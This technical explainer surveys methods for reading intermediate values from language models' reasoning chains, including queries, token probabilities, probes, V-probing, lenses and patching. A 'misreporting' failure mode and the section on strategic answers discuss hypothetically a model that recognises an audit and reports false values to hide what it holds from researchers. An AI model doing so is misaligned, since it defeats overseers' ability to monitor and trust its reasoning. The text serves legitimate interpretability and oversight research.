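P is the model's probability for each digit as the next token. Papers should always report the total in the brackets too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "5" a probability of 0.04, "6" a probability of 0.01, and nearly all the rest to words such as "unknown". The normalised probability of 5 is 0.8, which looks confident, although the model would probably have written a word instead of a digit. Boppana and colleagues normalised over the four answer letters in this way, using a letter's logit only if the letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens.

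Values with several digits are harder. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* avoids the problem by using only numerical questions whose answer is a single token. Many useful values wouldn't qualify, since in all four models that Merin tested, two of them from the Qwen2.5 family, each digit is its own token. The probability of a longer value is a product:

> P(12) = P("1") × P("2" after "1") × P(end after "12")

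The final term, the probability of the comma or other token that ends the number, is easy to forget. Suppose that "1" has a probability of 0.7, and that after it the model writes "2" with probability 0.8 or ends the number with probability 0.2. The probability of 1 is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability of 12 is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 if the number always ends after the "2". Someone who looked only at the first token would wrongly conclude that B is 1. Some researchers divide the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens so that long values aren't at a disadvantage, but the result is no longer the probability that the model will write the value. It is simpler to use candidates with the same number of digits.

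For two-digit final answers, Merin supplied the correct tens digit and examined the model just before it wrote the units digit. Doing the same in a query would reveal part of the value, so the query would test only the units digit.

Probabilities can also pick up changes that the top reply misses. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far the log-probability of the final answer drops when a step and everything after it is removed. Applied to B, the same idea gives:

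> gain = log p(5 | chain up to "B = 2 + 3") − log p(5 | no chain)

If the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the gain in log probability is about 0.69. But if the model's top reply is 5 both times, counting replies would show no effect from restating the sum.

Comparisons of elicited and stated values usually start with the match rate, the share of problems in which the two are equal. Accuracy is a separate measure that compares the elicited value with the correct one. If the chain contains the error "B = 6" and the model replies 6, the reply matches but is wrong. If the chain is cut before it states B, researchers should compare the reply with the value the full chain states later. Unusable replies should count as non-matches. If the model may reply "not yet determined", researchers should report how often it gave a value and, separately, how often those values matched.

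When the researcher asks at many cuts, some replies will change briefly and then change back. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* smooths these out by accepting a new answer only after it has appeared at k cuts in a row. With k = 2, the replies 3, 3, 5, 3, 5, 5 become 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5. On numerical questions, this reduced the average number of changes in Qwen3-4B's final answer from 7.15 to 1.64 per chain. Smoothing also delays the record of a lasting change by k − 1 cuts. That matters little for a final answer in a long chain, but the running example has only a few steps, so smoothing could hide when the model becomes able to report B.

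### Correcting for guesses

A high match rate can come from guessing if some values are common. Merin ran a sanity check in which a probe had to read the last digit of the largest number in a question. It scored 40.8%, exactly what it would have scored by always choosing the most common digit. Elicited values have the same problem, and the usual correction is:

> corrected agreement = (M − M₀) / (1 − M₀)

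The score (M − M₀)/(1 − M₀) corrects the match rate, M, for the rate expected from guessing, M₀. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than guessing. If guesses give each value as often as the model's replies do, M₀ is calculated by multiplying the share of chains that state each value by the share of replies that give it, then adding the products. The score is then Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters.

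In an invented example, a researcher tests 100 problems. The researcher asks the model for B before its chain begins, and the chain later gives B as either 5 or 6.

| | Model replies 5 | Model replies 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain states 5 | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Chain states 6 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The elicited and stated values match in 74 + 4 = 78 of the 100 problems, a match rate of 78%. The rate expected from guessing is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so corrected agreement is (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.15. With only 100 problems, the match rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the four-point excess over guessing could be chance.

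A model that always replied 5 would do better, with 80 matches. The problem is clearest in the second row of the table, where the value stated in the chain is 6 and the model's reply matches it in only 4 of 20 cases. Reporting the match rate separately for each stated value is therefore useful, and choosing problems in which every digit is equally common prevents most of the trouble.

The correction removes the effect of common values, but not of copying. If the text is cut after "B = 5", a model that copies the 5 gets a corrected agreement close to 1. The researcher can compare the model with a simple copying rule, such as always giving the last number in the text. After "B = 2 + 3", that rule gives 3, so it can't explain a reply of 5.

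### Access to the model

Continuing the text or closing the reasoning early requires prefilling, which means writing part of the model's output for it. Asking a question in a new turn doesn't itself require prefilling, but the partial chain must stay in the model's input, and the model must reply without reasoning again. Calculating normalised probabilities requires access to the scores of individual tokens. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow all of this, and Boppana and colleagues used two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

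Anthropic's current models give users very little control over how a reply is generated. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, users can't turn off either model's reasoning, and a request that prefills the reply returns an error. The guide also tells users to leave out the temperature setting. Earlier documentation from Anthropic allowed prefilling on older Claude models, but only when extended reasoning was off.

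Testers also need to read the model's reasoning, which Anthropic restricts. Its *Preserved thinking* says that the company returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, and that if a user has changed the conversation before a block, the request fails or the user can choose to have the block removed. The purpose is to stop competitors from training their own models on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says users can get summaries of the reasoning, but a summary might omit or reword "B = 5", so it isn't a reliable source for the stated value. Token probabilities aren't available through this SDK either. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of the same page, lists the field for them as always empty.

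OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's reasoning settings, which run from "low" to "max" with no option to turn reasoning off. The company's guide to the model describes mid-turn steering, which lets a user send an update while the model is working. OpenAI keeps the completed work and includes the update in what follows. Such an update resembles an interruption, but the model can go on reasoning before it replies.

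Some earlier commercial models gave more access to token probabilities, but support was uneven. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that a request for the 20 most likely tokens worked in a test on GPT-5.4 with reasoning set to "none". In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, the user Jiri_Podivin reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected a similar request for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

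A researcher without token probabilities can repeat the query and count the replies, but with 20 repeats, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Prefilling has no such substitute. If the researcher pastes part of a worked solution into an ordinary message and asks a commercial model for B, the model reads the steps as someone else's work. If it can also reason privately before replying, it can solve the whole problem from the beginning, so a reply of 5 is almost no evidence about what it could have reported at the cut.

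## What the model's reply measures

Suppose a researcher stops the chain after "B = 2 + 3", asks for B, and the model replies 5. This reply doesn't establish that the model held 5 at the cut, meaning that its hidden states already encoded the value. The model replies after processing the query and can attend to the whole problem and everything in the chain, so it could have arrived at 5 only then. A wrong reply is also ambiguous, because the model might have held the right value and failed to report it.

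| Failure | In the running example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The chain already contains "B = 5", and the model repeats the 5 | Cut the chain before it states the value |
| Computing on request | The model adds 2 and 3 only when the query asks for B | Ask without the chain; give the same text to a second model |
| Disruption | The model would have written 5, but the interruption makes it reply 3 | Ask without the chain; let an uninterrupted copy continue |
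| Misreporting | The model holds 5 and goes on to use it, but replies 6 | Let an uninterrupted copy continue |

### Copying and reading from the text

Cutting before the value appears is easy in a four-line chain but harder in a reasoning model's long chain, which often goes back over earlier work and may mention a value well before the line that formally derives it. The researcher should search everything before the cut for the value in any form, including "five", and for lines that reveal it indirectly, such as "A = 1 + 5", which reveals B as clearly as "B = 5" does.

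A second model can show how much the text reveals. The researcher gives it the problem and the same partial chain and asks for B. If it replies 5 as often as the first model does, the first model's replies are no evidence of anything beyond what a reader could work out from the text. The second model has to be a different one because a model rereading its own saved chain computes the same hidden states as before (apart from rounding), so the control would just repeat the original test. It should also be about as good at these sums, since a much stronger model would solve the problem without the chain and a much weaker one would fail because it can't do the arithmetic.

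Wrong values are more informative here than right ones. The first model might be about to write "B = 6" by mistake. If it replies 6 and the second model replies 5, the reply reflects something about the first model's own processing. But the first model may have made the mistake only when asked.

### Computing on request

The best evidence that models compute things on request comes from the box task, in which a text about objects in seven boxes ends with a query such as "Box 1 contains the". Tang and colleagues tested whether models keep a record of all the boxes as they read. They trained two sets of 100 linear probes, each with one probe per object, on the hidden state at the query's last word, "the". Each global probe was trained to predict which box held its object, or that no box did. Each local probe was trained to predict only whether its object was in the box named in the query.

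Most of the 100 objects never appear in a given text, so a probe can score well by always predicting that its object is absent. Tang and colleagues therefore also reported accuracy on only the objects that the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, an older Meta model trained on code, the global probes stayed below 30% at every layer, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

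The 90% is somewhat inflated because most of the mentioned objects aren't in the queried box, so "no" is usually right. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. Similar probes did much worse on hidden states from the sentences before the query. They found 29% of the objects in the relevant box, and only 13% of the objects they placed there were correct.

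When the model correctly completes "Box 1 contains the", it has apparently assembled the answer at that moment from separate mentions of the objects. If the query had named Box 2, the model would have assembled that box's contents instead. A researcher could ask about each of the seven boxes in a separate run, get a correct reply every time, and wrongly conclude that the model had held the contents of every box all along.

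The models' mistakes fit this explanation. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction to remove an object seems to mark the object itself, whichever box it is in. They then wrote texts that place the hat in Box 3 but include an instruction to remove it from Box 0, which should change nothing. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the object from its real box in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. A model that kept an accurate record of each box should not make this error.

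These results are limited because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and because the models were older and replied without any written reasoning. In this task, the queried contents are also the final answer. The text also names every object, which Tang and colleagues suspect reduces the need for a running record. Arithmetic may be different, since B's value has to be calculated, and Kudo and colleagues' best probe could read B about half the time before the chain began.

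Asking for B without the chain shows how much a model can do on request. If it does almost as well with no chain as after "B = 2 + 3", the researcher learns almost nothing about the chain from the replies at the cut. Even if the chain helps a lot, the model may have done the addition only when the query arrived. The researcher can't rule this out from replies alone, because every reply comes after a query, and would need to examine hidden states from before the query.

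### How interruption changes behaviour

Stopping a model partway through its reasoning is unusual, and the model may respond in unusual ways. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* mainly tested three open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, on maths and programming problems. The researchers interrupted each chain of reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. All the results concern the models' final answers.

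When the researchers closed the reasoning section early, later cuts generally gave more accurate answers. But on hard problems the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer than usual. The researchers call this reasoning leakage. On maths problems, supplying the opening of the answer tended to shorten the replies but also made them less accurate, so some of the earlier accuracy probably came from reasoning after the cut. On programming problems it made little difference, because the models often continued their reasoning in code comments. Without the one-token limit, a researcher who asked for B could easily get a value that came from this extra reasoning.

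When the researchers used a softer interruption, inserting a request to answer faster, some models ended their reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this panic. GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 30% of runs on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, when the request came 30% of the way through. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did so more often, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

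The researchers also inserted corrections to the problem, such as a changed number. The models often questioned whether the correction was genuine and kept working on the old version, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. On the easier maths problems, adding a few sentences in the model's own voice saying that the update really came from the user was enough to fix this. A query for B in the middle of the reasoning might similarly lead the model to comment on the question instead of answering it.

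Most cuts fell at a fixed fraction of the chain, often mid-sentence, but moving them to the nearest paragraph break made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B on maths problems. The researchers also regrouped the AIME results by the number of characters the model had written before the cut, and found the same general pattern. For three of the models, early cuts did almost no harm on the problems with the shortest chains, which tend to be the easiest. On the problems with the longest chains, accuracy was already low without any interruption, and the clearest losses were on problems with chains of intermediate length. Cutting mid-sentence doesn't seem to harm final answers by itself, but paragraph cuts remain a poor choice for intermediate values.

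The researchers couldn't interrupt commercial models in this way, so they tried a substitute on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They turned off its internal reasoning and had it write its reasoning in a visible field. Leakage, panic and doubts about corrections appeared again. But the model performed much worse than normal, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a test of its real reasoning.

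Editing a chain can also change how the model processes it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, gave GPT-OSS-20B three-digit additions with standardised chains, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They then changed a number partway through, for example the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the model wrote 641 next. The model followed the altered number at this step only 21.1% of the time.

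That result seems to understate how much the model relies on its written steps in an ordinary run. Kang and colleagues then recorded the model's attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) in unaltered runs on other problems, and forced the model to use them on the altered chains. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time with these patterns, compared with 14.7% with patterns from other altered runs. This suggests that the model normally shifts its attention away from a number that doesn't fit. It is unclear whether a query, which adds no false number, causes a similar shift.

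Asking the model without the chain also gives a baseline for detecting disruption. If the model replies 5 with no chain but 3 when interrupted after "B = 2 + 3", either the interruption or something in the chain caused the error. Comparing the reply with an uninterrupted copy's output, as at the "B =" cut, helps to show which.

### Checking the reply against the continuation

A misreport can look the same as disruption, because in both cases the model replies 6 and the uninterrupted copy writes 5. Changing the form of the query helps tell them apart. If adding "B =" gets a 5 and a question in a new turn gets a 6, the form of the query probably caused the 6. If every form gets a 6 while the uninterrupted copy keeps writing 5, a misreport becomes more plausible, and a probe could check whether the hidden states still contain a 5.

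One continuation isn't enough when the model picks its words partly at random. If seven out of ten continuations give 5 and three give 6, a reply of 6 may reflect only the model's uncertainty.

The continuation also has to reach the value soon after the cut, as an early comparison of resampling, asking and probing shows. It used five small Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained specifically for reasoning. The questions were simple maths problems with three options, and the target was the final answer. At the end of each sentence in a chain, the researcher did three things:

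- generated ten new continuations and recorded where they ended up;
- added "The answer is" to the partial chain and recorded the reply;
- used a linear probe on the model's middle layer to predict which answer the chain would reach.

In all but the smallest model, when the original chain was correct, almost all new continuations also reached the right answer, wherever in the chain they started. But when asked directly for the answer, the models did barely better 60–80% of the way through the chain than at the beginning. The probes were hardly better than chance until close to the end, where the chain calculates the answer.

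These models would reliably get to the right answer, but they don't seem to have worked it out yet when asked, so their replies shouldn't be called misreports. The same could happen with B if the chain is cut several steps before it calculates B. Cutting just after "B =" avoids this problem.

The researcher also trained new probes to predict the models' replies at each cut, instead of the final answer, but these gave a false signal because they had learned the models' preferences for certain answer letters. These preferences were strongest in the smaller models. The smallest chose "C" on 74% of questions without a chain and never chose "A". Some models also preferred different letters at different points in the chain. The probes seemed to work well, and early in the chain their predictions split into two distinct groups that later merged, as if the models had started with one answer and then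 switched to another. Most of this effect disappeared when the researcher balanced the training data to remove the letter preferences. Agreement between a probe and a model's replies is therefore weak evidence of a held value if both could reflect the same bias.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on intermediate facts with their household agents. In 100 cases, they asked the agent a yes-or-no question about an object it had just received information about. They then let the agent continue normally and compared its reply with what its next written thought implied about the same object. The reply matched 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". An agent that always gave the same reply would have scored 100% on one and 0% on the other, so a preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain the agreement.

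This is good evidence that the query didn't badly disrupt the agent, and that its replies predict what it will write next. It doesn't show that the agent held the fact before the query. The relevant observation was already in the text, so the agent could have read it once for the reply and again for the thought. The evidence also doesn't show that the agent's thought reflects its hidden states, since the reply and the thought are both text and could be wrong in the same way.

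In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took cases where the agent had ignored an observation and shortened its history to the last two turns, which made the observation easy to find. The agent still ignored it in 95% of cases, so trouble finding it in a long text can't explain most of these errors. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings, both the agent's replies and its success rate improved. That fits the idea that the replies track something the agent acts on, though the added text could have improved each of them separately.

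Agreement between a reply and a continuation also depends on how hard the problem is. A model that nearly always gets B right will nearly always agree with itself, whatever happens inside it. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoid this by using multiple-choice questions where every option is correct. The result then depends on whether the model's choice stays the same as the text grows, not on its skill at finding the right answer. They found that size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further training on code and maths helped. Models with that training also made more logical errors, so a model can be more consistent without reasoning better.

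In a version for the running example, the researcher might ask the model to choose any digit for B and then work out A. Just before the model writes B, the researcher could ask for its value and compare the reply with the value of B in several continuations. Because no digit is correct, agreement couldn't come from solving the same sum twice. It could still come from the model choosing one digit more often than others, so the researcher would need to correct for guesses.

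### Could a model answer strategically?

In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) tried to track a model's beliefs as it solved a logical problem, to learn which parts of its reasoning influence the final answer and which only sound plausible. One objection to studies that interrupt the reasoning to question the model is that it might recognise the question as an audit and give a plausible reply whatever its hidden states contain.

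To hide a value, the model would have to recognise the test and keep track of one value while reporting another. There is little reason to worry about this when the question is whether B is 5. It matters more when the model could have a motive to hide the answer, such as when the question is whether an agent has worked out that a file is off limits.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the recognition step. The researchers altered half of the chains of thought from four large open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Some alterations were drastic, such as deleting the second half of a chain or replacing the whole chain with another model's. The researchers warned the models that someone might have changed their reasoning and asked whether this had happened.

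The models usually did only modestly better than chance, and often the difference wasn't statistically significant. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. They spotted changes to other models' chains about as well as changes to their own, which suggests they were noticing odd reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of what they themselves would write.

In another test, Napa and colleagues told the models that a step had been added, removed or reworded and asked where. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the models found an irrelevant added step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, depending on the model. They almost never found a missing or reworded step.

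Kang and colleagues labelled 60 continuations of altered chains by hand and found that GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected the planted error in 73.3% of them. A wrong sum contradicts the numbers around it, so a model can correct it without detecting that someone tampered with the text. The models in Napa and colleagues' tests had to detect changes that often left no contradiction, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

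These results are only weak evidence against the objection. A model can recognise a question like "What is the value of B at this point in your working?" without detecting a hidden edit, because the question is in the text. Napa and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. They couldn't test the strongest commercial models, which don't allow prefilling, and they suspect those models would be the best at detecting changes. These experiments found no strategic replies about intermediate values, but they weren't designed to look for them.

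To check for strategic replies, a researcher can compare queries that look like tests with queries that don't. Adding "B =" where the model was about to write it anyway is probably the hardest query for it to recognise as a test. If the model replies 5 to that and something else to an explicit question, and ordinary paraphrases don't produce the same difference, a strategic reply is one possible explanation. The comparison would miss a model that also wrote the false value in its chain of thought, because the stated and elicited values would agree. Only the decoded or used value could then reveal the mismatch.

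## Reading values from hidden states

A reply to a query can't show whether the model had B's value before the query. A researcher can avoid this problem by reading the value from hidden states that the model computed before the cut point. But the result then depends on the researcher's tool, and some tools can do part of the calculation or give the model another chance to do it.

### Training a linear probe

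As described earlier, a linear probe gives each digit *d* a score, **w**_d · **h** + b_d, where **h** is the hidden state, and picks the digit with the highest. To train the probe, researchers turn the ten scores into probabilities:

> p(d) = e^(score of d) / [e^(score of 0) + … + e^(score of 9)]

They then adjust the weights to reduce the average loss over the training problems, where the loss on each problem is −log p(correct digit). A probability of 0.5 for the correct digit gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Each hidden state in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe for ten digits has 35,850 adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to memorise training problems.

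In Kudo and colleagues' problems, B is often the sum or difference of two digits and has to be a single digit, which allows only 110 such expressions. If the researchers had split their problems at random, almost every expression in the test set would also have appeared dozens of times in the 10,000 training problems. The probe could then have learned that the hidden state produced by "2 + 3" goes with the label 5, even if the model had never added the numbers. The researchers therefore kept the expressions in the test set out of the training set. To label a test expression such as "1 + 2" correctly, the probe has to rely on something that the expression's hidden state shares with the states for other expressions equal to 3, such as "5 − 2".

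This doesn't rule out every shortcut. If the hidden state encodes the operands a and b separately, each as a position on a number line, a linear probe can do the addition itself by giving each digit d the score 2d(a + b) − d². For 2 + 3, the digits 4, 5 and 6 get scores of 24, 25 and 24, so the probe picks 5. The same rule works for sums that were not in the probe's training data. Mixing addition and subtraction, as Kudo and colleagues do, limits this shortcut, because one set of weights can't add b in some problems and subtract it in others. But a probe that always added would still get the additions right, so an accuracy of around 50% is only weak evidence that the model has done the calculation.

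Probes for long chains of thought also need to be tested on chains they weren't trained on, because hidden states from the same chain resemble one another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a state from a chain into a run without one will produce the right final answer. The researchers divide the questions into five groups and test each group with a probe trained on the other four. Copying produced the right answer for only 17% of states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe that always predicted failure would therefore have been right 83% and 72% of the time, and the researchers use a score that such guessing can't raise.

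### V-probing

A separate probe for every token works only if all the problems have the same layout. Word problems vary in length and in the quantities they mention, so Ye and colleagues developed V-probing, where V stands for variable. For the running example before the chain begins, the input would be:

> A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? **[start marker] B [end marker]**

The model processes this text, and a linear layer predicts B's value from the last layer's hidden state at the end marker. The researchers keep the model's own weights fixed and train only the linear layer and a small update to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The update helps the model handle the unfamiliar markers. Each vector in their main model has 768 numbers, but the update has rank 8, so it can move the vectors in only eight independent directions.

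V-probing is therefore partly a query and partly a probe. The model doesn't have to write a reply, and the linear layer learns from labelled examples. But the model receives the variable's name and runs all its layers before the researcher takes the reading, so it could do the addition in "2 + 3" at that point. A V-probe that outputs 5 shows that the model can get B from the text with a little help, but not that its hidden states already encoded B at the cut point.

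The main control is to repeat the V-probe's training on a model with random weights. If the V-probe does badly there, its trained parts can't be solving the task alone. This control matters because Ye and colleagues trained each V-probe for 100,000 steps with 128 or 256 examples per step, far more data than the 10,000 problems used for each of Kudo and colleagues' probes.

The random-model control sometimes scores well above chance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, used V-probing to predict the correct final answer to several kinds of problem. Their random models mostly scored close to chance, but on the easy and medium versions of a multiple-choice deduction task, they scored 57% and 55%, where guessing would give 25%. The pretrained model scored 100% on both, so its weights clearly helped, but some of that score probably came from patterns that the parts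 trained for probing could learn on their own.

### The logit lens, tuned lens and Patchscopes

The logit lens needs no training. A model's output layer normally converts only the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token. As *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains, researchers can apply the same layer to earlier hidden states to see which token scores highest at each stage. Just before the digit in "B = 5", for example, the top token might be 3 in a middle layer and 5 a few layers later.

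The logit lens has no trained classifier, so it can't have learned to do the addition. But it reads candidates for the next token, so if the model holds a 5 in its hidden state while it is about to write a comma, the 5 may not show up. Early layers may also encode numbers in a form that the output layer can't convert.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with the second problem. It uses a linear conversion for each layer, trained so that the output layer's predictions from the converted hidden state come as close as possible to the model's final predictions. The tuned lens still mainly shows what the model is about to write.

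Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) copies a hidden state into a different prompt designed to make the model put the state's content into words. The prompt might repeat several words in pairs and end with a placeholder, which the researcher replaces with the hidden state. If the model then writes "5", the state probably contained information about 5. As with V-probing, the model processes the state further before it gives the value.

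| Method | What the researcher trains | Does the model do more processing first? | What it reads best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for each possible value | No | One variable at a fixed position |
| V-probing | A small input update and an output layer | Yes, on the variable's name | Any variable with a name |
| Logit lens | Nothing | No | The next token |
| Tuned lens | A conversion for each layer | No | The next token |
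| Patchscopes | Usually nothing | Yes, in a second prompt | Whatever the second prompt asks for |

### When B and A become readable

Kudo and colleagues used linear probes to find out when nine open models compute the intermediate value and the final answer. The models were released in 2024 and had 3 to 34 billion parameters. Each prompt gave three worked examples of the same difficulty before the problem. With these examples, the models solved nearly every problem, except that Llama 3.2 3B solved only 38% at the hardest level.

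They counted a variable as readable from the first token at which a probe on any layer was more than 90% accurate. Thresholds from 85% to 95% gave much the same pattern, though some variables in Llama 3.2 3B never reached the higher ones. The table gives the best accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B before and during the chain. It gives two figures where the paper's own tables disagree.

| Level | Example | Before the chain | During the chain |
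|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | A 35.8%, B 100% | A 100%, B 100% |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | A 49.2%, B 21.6% or 21.2% | A 100%, B 94.7% or 100% |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | A 17.9%, B 50.5% | A 97.4% or 100%, B 100% |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | A 17.2%, B 47.7%, C 43.7% | A 100%, B 100%, C 23.7% |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | A 18.1%, B 22.6%, C 50.6% | A 100%, B 100%, C 100% |

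Probe accuracy before the chain depends mostly on how many calculations the variable requires. A value that the question gives directly, such as B at level 1, is always readable. Values that take one calculation are readable about 36% to 51% of the time. For values that take two or more, accuracy is between 17% and 23%, close to what a probe could get by always predicting the most common digit. So at level 3, the probes found some sign of the intermediate value before the chain but almost none of the final answer.

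In all nine models at level 3, probe accuracy during the chain first passed the 90% threshold for B in the line "B = 5" and for A in the line "A = 6". In Qwen2.5-7B, B became readable at token 16 of the chain, one token before the 5 itself. Near-perfect accuracy is expected at that point, because the model is about to write the digit and almost always gets it right. The more informative result is that no probe passed 90% earlier, even while the model was writing "B = 2 + 3".

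The probes' scores for reading B before the chain ranged from 28.9% in Mistral-Nemo 12B to 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. They scored 50.5% on both the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Current models can do much more arithmetic without writing it down, so B would probably be easier to read from them before the chain, but that wouldn't show whether they use it.

The format of the worked examples also matters, because the model sees them before the question. In an extra experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the examples used either a shorter chain, "B = 5, A = 6", or only the answer, "A = 6". In both cases, the probes read B correctly about 69% of the time before the model began to write, up from 50.5% with the full chain. Accuracy for A rose from 18% to 35% with the shorter chain and to 41% with only the answer. The model seems to do more of the calculation in advance when the examples show less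 written reasoning. With no chain, it still got 77.8% of the answers right. The finding that models calculate these values during the chain therefore depends partly on the kind of chain the examples show.

Kudo and colleagues also emphasise that neither variable ever passed the 90% threshold in the answer-only format. They suggest that when a model can't solve a problem, its hidden states may not contain a readable solution either. This fits the average results, but not the cases mentioned earlier in which Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong B after the probes had read the right one. In one, the model wrote 0 when B should have been 4. Kudo and colleagues don't report how common such cases were. One possible cause they mention is that the model represents calculated digits and digits from the question in similar ways and confuses the two.

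### Does the model skip values it doesn't need?

C at level 4 is a distractor. Kudo and colleagues report that in Qwen2.5-7B, the probes never read its value correctly more than 44% of the time, while they reached 100% for A and B. They suggest that the model may save computation by not working out unneeded variables.

The comparison is less clear than it looks, because the probes reached 100% on A and B only during the chain, when the model wrote their values, and it never wrote C's. Before the chain, the probes read B correctly 47.7% of the time and C 43.7%, a gap of four points. In Qwen2.5-32B they read C slightly better than B, at 64.4% against 62.8%. In the other models B was between about 4 and 13 points ahead. C's equation always came after B's, so its position may also have affected the results.

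Most of these models may give some priority to the values they need, but the effect before the chain of thought is small. That isn't surprising, because the final question comes after both equations. While the model is reading "B = 2 + 3" and "C = 4 + 5", it can infer which one will matter only from the worked examples.

### Patching the question and the chain

A readable value may still go unused, so Kudo and colleagues also ran patching experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B at level 3. They took pairs of problems such as these:

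> A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4; A = ? (B is 6 and A is 7)
>
> A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3; A = ? (B is 4 and A is 6)

The researchers saved the hidden states from the first problem and pasted them into the run on the second, one block at a time. Each block covered all the tokens of one equation in four neighbouring layers. They kept the second problem's text unchanged up to a chosen token and let the model write only that token. They counted a patch as successful if the model wrote the first problem's value.

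They did this for the digit in "B = 5", the second number in "A = 1 + 5" and the final answer in "A = 6" (to use the running example's numbers again). In each case the model relied mainly on the latest line with the information it needed:

- For "B = 5", as noted earlier, the chain's own "B = 2 + 3" mattered and the same equation in the question hardly did.
- For "A = 1 + 5", patching "B = 5" worked and patching "B = 2 + 3" did not, so the model seems to have read the written result instead of adding 2 and 3 again.
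- The final answer depended strongly on the later part of the chain and only slightly on the question.

The other Qwen models showed much the same pattern, except for the version trained specially for maths. The maths version and the models from other families had a weak link between the question and "B = 5".

The chain gets its equations from the question, but the experiment can't detect this influence because the researchers keep the text fixed. A patch to four of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers could fail because the other layers still hold the original information. A successful patch to "B = 2 + 3" moves the operands along with any sum the model has already worked out, so it can't show which of them the model used.

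Kudo and colleagues conclude that models work out both the intermediate value and the final answer while they write the chain, and that the chain is faithful to the final answer, at least in controlled settings like theirs. They limit this conclusion to the link between the chain and the answer, and leave open how far the question determines the chain's content. They also think the result may not hold for tasks easy enough to solve without a chain. Merin's re-test was consistent with their conclusion when models answered directly, but was inconclusive when the models wrote a chain.

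The evidence is strongest for the final answer, A, because the probes could barely read it before the chain of thought. The probes often found the correct value of B that early, so the argument that the model doesn't need this early value depends on the patching results.

### Models trained only on school mathematics

In 2024, Ye and colleagues used V-probing on small models that they had trained from scratch on their synthetic word problems. The main model had 12 layers and solved 99% of problems like those in its training data. They tested whether its hidden states contained six kinds of information about the quantities in a problem:

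- whether the answer depends on the quantity;
- whether one quantity depends on another;
- whether the chain has already calculated the quantity;
- the quantity's value, or "not yet known";
- whether the model could calculate the quantity in the next step;
- whether the quantity is both ready to calculate and necessary.

The V-probes did well on all six, except on the longest problems, where the model often failed. But the results for values don't show whether the model worked anything out early. The correct label for a quantity was "not yet known" until the chain had calculated it, so a V-probe that gave the right number one line too soon would have counted as wrong. High accuracy shows that the model can retrieve an intermediate value it has already written.

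The model planned which quantities to calculate. Before it wrote the first line of its solution, the V-probes predicted whether a quantity was necessary with more than 99% accuracy, on problems no longer than those in training. They also predicted which quantities depended on which before the model had processed the question. Accuracy was about 98% or higher for both "yes" and "no" cases, so favoring the more common label doesn't explain the results.

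Some of the model's mistakes were also detectable before it began writing its solution. When Ye and colleagues changed the final question in some problems, the model wrote more unnecessary steps. V-probes applied at that point correctly labelled the quantities in those steps as unnecessary less than half the time, and only about a fifth of the time on the harder problems. The model seems to have included many of these steps because it had wrongly classed them as necessary, rather than through random slips while writing.

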